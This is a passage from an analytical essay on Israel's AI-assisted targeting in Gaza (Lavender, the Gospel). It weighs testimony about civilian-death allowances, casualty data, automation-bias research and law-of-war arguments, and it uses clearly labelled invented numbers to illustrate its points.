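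The ceiling of about 20 civilian deaths per strike is well supported, and the army has not clearly denied it. The dispute is over whether officers weighed each strike below that ceiling. The army says they always had to, while Abraham's sources said they did not for junior targets.

They also needed a reasonable estimate to weigh. Two people told The Washington Post that software counted the civilians in an area using drone footage and phones connecting to cell towers. This method is more sophisticated than the neighbourhood averages Abraham's sources described, and the army may have used different methods at different times.

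The claim about 500 civilians is much weaker. One anonymous witness in NAZA says that there was once an approval for 500, but that he does not know how many people died. He describes an on-screen map of the neighbourhood where staff could select a building and see how many people a strike might harm. The army replied that nobody had credibly alleged a strike that killed close to 500 people. The claim could still be true, since a strike can kill far fewer people than planners expected or never take place, but the witness is the only evidence for it. Abraham made such approvals sound more common when he told Reuters that "sometimes it can be 500". The army's denial is consistent with the roughly 300 deaths that one of Abraham's earlier sources said the army had accepted in the strike on Ayman Nofal.

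### What the death counts can show

In August 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported figures from a classified military intelligence database. The database lists 47,653 people whom the army considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the army had recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and about 1,570 as probably dead, or about 8,900 in total. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If that count includes all 8,900, the other 83% of the dead were people the army had not listed as fighters.

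The same calculation works for other estimates of how many fighters Israel had killed:

| Fighters killed | Who gave the figure | Civilian share of 53,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Database, certain deaths only | 86% |
| 8,900 | Database, certain and probable deaths | 83% |
| 20,000 | Herzi Halevi, outgoing chief of staff, January 2025 | 62% |
| 23,000 | Military sources cited by an Israeli research centre, June 2025 | 57% |
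| 26,500 | Number needed for the 1:1 ratio that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed in 2024 | 50% |

Intelligence sources said the database omits fighters whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. These omissions make the civilian share look too high, while civilians missing from the ministry's count would make it look too low. The evidence therefore doesn't support the words "at least" in the headline, but even the higher public estimates of fighters killed imply that most of the dead were civilians.

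The army confirmed that the database exists and did not dispute the figures in its first reply to the journalists. Three weeks later it told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect, but did not give correct ones. The sources said that the higher public totals came partly from field commanders' reports, and that troops regularly recorded dead civilians as militants. The Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada said that Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials had put their losses at about 6,500 in December 2024, including political members, which is closer to the database's figure than the public totals are.

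The 53,000 deaths include people killed by ground troops, by artillery and in air strikes that did not involve Lavender or the Gospel, so the figures do not show whether the software raised the death toll or, as the army claims, lowered it. Testing either claim would require comparing strikes that began with a software recommendation with similar strikes that did not.

The army could also use the list of names to test Lavender, by counting how many of the 37,000 people the system reportedly marked are on it. According to the sources, the list comes from the groups' own internal documents, which the journalists could not verify. The count would be a better test than the sample check early in the war, though it would miss members who are absent from the documents. Nobody has published such a comparison.

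### The dispute over NAZA

The most careful criticism of the film is *NAZA's allegation of a system* (Grobman, 2026), an opinion article for Israel National News. Grobman allows that the witnesses may be truthful about what they saw, but objects that most of them worked in intelligence, one calling himself a "small cog", and did not see everything that commanders considered before approving a strike. He also argues that an estimate of 20 civilian deaths leaves out the target's importance, which is the other side of the proportionality calculation. An army has to make such estimates to limit harm, he adds, so their existence does not prove indifference to civilians.

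i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) reports the army's example of a witness who remembers a preliminary estimate for an area but does not know what precautions commanders chose later. The army also complained that the film gives no dates, places, targets or casualty figures for the strikes its witnesses describe, and cites no directives or records from the time.

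This is a strong objection to using the testimony as proof of what the whole army intended, as the directors do when they conclude that the killing of civilians was premeditated. It is weaker against what intelligence officers said about identifying targets, because that was their own job. Some witnesses may also have seen more of the process than the critics assume. The directors wrote in +972 Magazine that one officer had listened to families in their homes and then given the clearance to bomb them, but outsiders cannot check what post he held.

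The army had little basis for judging the film when it first rejected it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that, days after the premiere, the army had not decided whether to investigate because its officials had not seen the film. The army's October rebuttal relied on press reports, the directors' public comments and the account of a representative who had attended a screening. The army blamed the directors, saying they had refused to give it a copy and had not put their allegations to it before publication. If the directors did not seek a response, that is a serious failing, because the army's reply might have exposed mistakes.

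The witnesses feared retaliation and asked the directors to conceal their identities. The reaction to the film makes that fear understandable. Israel's culture minister accused the directors of treason, the chief of staff said the army would examine legal action against "those involved", and crowds gathered outside the home of the family of Rachel Szor, who directed the film with Abraham. The directors also chose not to dwell on the witnesses' motives, so viewers have little basis for judging who might have a reason to exaggerate.

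*נז״א*, the Hebrew website where Abraham and Szor's film is now available in full, has a section on how the directors checked the film's claims. It also lists the reporting behind the film, with six pieces from Local Call and six from other outlets, including the New York Times and Washington Post investigations. The outside reporting is more useful because several of the Local Call pieces use the directors' own interviews. It supports the ceiling of 20 civilians and the scoring of individuals, but a list of articles cannot establish that each witness held the post he described.

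## Whether human review and the law of war can restrain such systems

The army answers its critics mainly by saying that a person approves every target and every strike. This review protects civilians only if the person can tell when the software is wrong and is free to act on that judgment.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a civilian as a target because Lavender marked him. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no alert appeared, as when an officer bombs a house because nothing on his screen showed that the target had left.

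In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for errors of commission in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

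In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, although in the experiment it was no more accurate than the other one. Kahn and colleagues count this as good judgement, as it would be in ordinary life, but the cadets were trusting a label. Israeli officers were also given a label to trust, since their own army had told them that Lavender was 90% accurate.

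The conditions were also much easier than those the Israeli officers described. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which made them look at the evidence first, whereas B. started from a name that Lavender had already marked. They made ten decisions, with no superior shouting at them for more targets. The cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission. The experiment is decent evidence that future officers can resist bad advice when they can check it, but weak evidence about what tired analysts did in October 2023.

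The number of targets also affects how well people can review them. Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, told Arab News that spending 20 seconds on each target would make meaningful human input "near impossible". *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, treats this as a general problem with military AI, which can propose targets faster than people can validate them.

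### A rule not to check

Abraham's sources described a general approval that required officers to confirm only that a junior target was male. This differs from automation bias, in which people who can weigh the evidence trust the machine too much. The approval did not require officers to look at the evidence, so even an officer who deeply distrusted the software could have approved the same names.

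Kahn and colleagues write that if a procedure requires soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior levels of the organisation, not with the operator's psychology. Training can reduce automation bias, but it cannot help much if commanders have ordered a shorter check.

They also doubt that the army approved targets in seconds, citing The Washington Post's investigation, and think that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The newspaper's range of three minutes to five hours is evidence that 20 seconds does not describe the whole system. But the range may not cover junior targets in the first weeks of the war, which B. was describing, and in either case commanders decided how much certainty was enough.

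### What officers have to verify

The American law professor Michael Schmitt gives the fullest legal defence of the tools in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), published in Articles of War, the online journal of West Point's Lieber Institute. He notes that an army may attack members of organised armed groups, as well as civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, so adding junior fighters to the target list is not unlawful in itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a narrower view, under which only members whose continuing role is to fight lose their protection. Under either view, a civil defence worker does not become a lawful target just because his phone records look like a fighter's.

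Schmitt argues that the tools should help an army tell fighters from civilians. Analysts can miss a relevant report when thousands arrive every day, and software that gathers everything known about a person or building makes this less likely. He thinks failing to use such a system could sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that Gal Dahan and Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser to the army, call the tools "a very preliminary" part of the process, with more careful human work to follow.

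Human Rights Watch objects to the tool itself as well as to the way the army used it. Under the laws of war, an attacker must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt about his status. Human Rights Watch argues that Lavender reverses this presumption by rating a whole population for suspicion, using criteria that an algorithm developed and nobody can properly examine. This argument is right if the army relies on the score alone to decide someone's status, because he then loses his protection without anyone having resolved the doubt. But it goes too far if analysts use the score only to choose whom to investigate, a choice armies have always had to make.

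### Whether a known error rate can be lawful

According to Schmitt, an attacker needs reasonable grounds to believe that a person is a lawful target, but does not need certainty. The law does not translate this standard into a percentage. Every method of identifying fighters makes some mistakes, even if nobody has measured its error rate. If a known error rate by itself made a method unlawful, armies would have a good reason never to measure one.

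An accuracy of 90% may not be good enough, because it is an average over a list, while the rule about doubt protects each person on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 people on a list of 1,000 each have a 95% chance of being a fighter, and the other 100, whose scores are just above the cut-off, each have a 45% chance. The list is 90% accurate overall, and an officer who knew only that average would approve every name, including the 100 people who are more likely to be civilians than fighters.

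Under the duty to take precautions, the legality of a mistaken strike also depends on whether the army could have prevented the error. The strike may still be lawful if no practical check would have caught the mistake, but if ten minutes with the raw intelligence would have exposed it, the army cannot excuse it by pointing out that nine other names were correct.

How much checking is practical depends on the situation. Schmitt notes that an army can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, while a suspected fighter who is not in a firefight takes far more effort. A man asleep at home with his family is in the second group. In one case that Abraham's sources described, seven hours passed between locating a man and bombing the building, so there was time to check again. An army can also give weight to military needs, and a slower campaign may get its own soldiers killed. That is a good reason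 for haste when a target is about to attack, but a much weaker one when the hurry comes from a demand for more targets that day.

Andersin concludes that lawful use of such systems requires slower decisions, thorough human review and commanders who understand the technology. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak are more critical, arguing in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research paper, that using Lavender leads to systematic violations. Whoever sets the cut-off also decides roughly how many civilians the list will include. An army that knows this cannot treat the resulting deaths as unforeseeable accidents, though it could still remove many of those civilians by checking the names on the list.

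Schmitt and Human Rights Watch disagree less about the law than their conclusions suggest. Schmitt assessed the tools in the abstract, without first-hand knowledge of how the army used them. He thought critics had taken the 20-second figure out of context, because other steps normally follow, but he called reports of analysts accepting whatever the systems produced "especially troubling". Human Rights Watch wrote that Israel would be violating the laws of war if it acted on the tools' output without enough scrutiny and civilians came to harm. For both, legality therefore depends largely on what the reviewers did, which the army has not disclosed.

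### The comparison with human error

Defenders of the tools can fairly reply that the alternative, a human analyst under the same pressure, also makes mistakes. Schmitt points out that analysts were careless and biased long before AI, and that soldiers often trust their own instincts over a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the finding.

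Their experiment seems to support Schmitt too. By their count, cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. But the number of trials they report is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the count probably includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the AI's. The real rate of distrust was probably lower.

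Evidence from real strikes is scarce. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined American strikes in Somalia around the time the US military introduced Project Maven, its first large AI targeting programme. He found that civilian harm rose, and found no evidence that the AI reduced harm. Other changes in the campaign may have caused the rise, but the findings still cast doubt on the assumption that AI makes targeting safer.

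Even if the software clearly made strikes more accurate, the army could hit more of the wrong people by carrying out more strikes. If a tool halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong person and the army carries out ten times as many strikes, it will hit five times as many wrong people. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay for +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that this has happened before. He writes that as Israeli bombs became more accurate, more people who were not the intended targets died, because precision became an argument for using force more often.

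### Proportionality and the fixed allowance

Even when a fighter is correctly identified, a strike on him is lawful only if it is also proportionate, which depends partly on his importance. Olivia Flasch, a lawyer who has advised the UN on the law of armed conflict, said in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that killing the mastermind of an armed group would be a high military advantage if it were likely to end the war, even if the commander ordering the strike were only 80% sure of his identity. She said the same reasoning does not apply to an ordinary fighter.

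An army can lawfully set a maximum number of civilian deaths for each rank of target, but a commander must still judge each strike below that limit and may have to refuse one that would kill three civilians. With an automatic allowance, which Abraham's sources described for junior targets, the army answers the legal question in advance instead of judging each strike.

Fixed limits on civilian deaths are consistent and easy to audit, and they may restrain an angry officer who would otherwise find almost any harm acceptable. But "junior fighter" covers both a man who fires anti-tank missiles at advancing troops and a man who guards a storeroom, and killing one brings a very different military advantage from killing the other. Schmitt puts the strength of Hamas's military wing at 30,000 to 40,000 when the war began, so losing one ordinary member would seldom change much. In an April 2024 post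 reproduced in *UN expert flags possible illegality of attacks*, Ben Saul, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, wrote that many Israeli strikes would be war crimes if the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

A fixed number also leaves out the chance that the strike will fail. In the earlier invented example, about 58% of strikes hit a house with the intended fighter in it, after errors in marking, phone tracking and timing. If every strike kills 15 civilians whether or not he is there, the army kills about 26 civilians for each fighter. A commander should reduce the anticipated advantage to reflect those errors, but he can do so only if he knows how large they are.

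Staying within the allowance for civilian deaths does not by itself make a strike lawful. Dorsey (2025) stresses that an attacker must exhaust the available precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. A strike expected to kill five civilians can therefore be unlawful if the army could practically have attacked the same man on his way home. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the law does not forbid attacks on fighters in their houses. But Abraham's sources said the army chose houses because the men were easier to find there, and convenience alone does not show that every alternative was impractical.

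*Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, quotes a veteran of Unit 8200 named Avi, who joined in 2000 and did not witness the use of Lavender. He called setting the parameters within which an algorithm can allow civilian deaths "the ultimate abdication of responsibility". That seems too strong for a ceiling, which leaves an identifiable person responsible for each strike. It fits an automatic allowance much better, because the officer who sees the house treats the number of permitted deaths as already decided by someone who never sees the house.

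### Adding up the strikes

Ben Daniel's central legal criticism is that examining attacks one at a time, as the laws of war do, reveals almost nothing about the overall result once an army produces targets by the thousand. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an army planned 1,000 strikes and allowed 15 expected civilian deaths in each, the approvals would together permit 15,000 deaths. Each reviewer would see a case involving 15, and nobody would have to decide whether 15,000 was acceptable.

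The total number of civilian deaths does not by itself make the strikes unlawful. If killing one fighter justified 15 civilian deaths, killing 1,000 fighters would bring 1,000 times the advantage and 1,000 times the harm. Some states, including the United Kingdom, hold that a commander may assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not only part by part. A commander who does this should assess the harm as a whole too.

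But reviewing each strike separately can miss problems that a total would reveal. If strikes kill 18 people on average when officers expected 15, each error looks small, but over 1,000 strikes the campaign kills 3,000 more civilians than anyone approved. Harm can also grow from strike to strike. A wounded child who would have survived in the first week may die in the sixth because earlier strikes have filled or closed the hospitals. The military advantage may also shrink if the armed group replaces its junior members faster than the army kills them.

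An army can limit the total number of civilians its strikes put at risk, as well as the number for each strike. The New York Times reported that Israel removed its daily limit on that total after 7 October. Courts can consider a whole campaign when they judge charges such as genocide, which Ben Daniel alleges and Israel denies, but they do so long after the strikes.

### Whether the AI or the policy caused the harm

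Ben Daniel argues that the intent came from Israel's leaders, who could not have killed on this scale without AI. He recounts an exchange that the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published. About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu said, and told him to bring down buildings.

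The story shows why an army might want software that produces targets quickly. It also weakens the claim that the software was essential, because a leader who does not care about targets can order bombing without them. The Belgian research institute GRIP (2025) thinks the destruction might have been the same without AI, and that nobody can know. Legal and technical experts who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024 blamed human decisions rather than machines acting on their own.

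In *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (2026), the abstract of a talk, Rehak objects to the emphasis on AI for another reason. He argues that the phrase "AI-enabled targeted killing" is misleading and conceals the systems' real goal, which he says is to produce civilian harm. His warning about the phrase is useful because talk of a killer algorithm can distract from the people who set the cut-off and the allowance. But his claim about the goal needs evidence of what commanders intended, and their intent cannot be inferred from how a scoring system works.

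Others think AI and looser rules together did the damage. A 2025 yearbook article from IEMed, a Mediterranean research institute in Barcelona, concludes that the army used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. Steven Feldstein, who studies military technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Washington Post that looser limits on civilian deaths and faster targeting together led to a higher death toll.

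Software that finds more targets and a policy that allows more civilian deaths per strike can multiply each other's effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts working by hand can find 250 targets and software raises this to 1,000, while a policy change raises the allowance from 3 expected civilian deaths per strike to 15.

| | 3 deaths allowed per strike | 15 deaths allowed per strike |
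|---|---|---|
| 250 targets, found by hand | 750 | 3,750 |
| 1,000 targets, found with software | 3,000 | 15,000 |

The software alone adds 2,250 permitted deaths and the policy alone adds 3,000. Together they add 14,250, so 9,000 of the additional deaths require both. There is no good way to divide those 9,000 between the software and the policy, because removing either would prevent them all.

The relative importance of software and policy probably differed by type of target. The army did not need Lavender to find a residential tower, and it had a stock of targets from before the war, so policy probably explains most of the bombing of high-rises in the first days. Strikes on the homes of junior fighters depended much more on both. According to B., the army needed software to find so many of these men, but when it allowed fewer civilian deaths per strike, his unit often could not attack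 them even after the software had found them.
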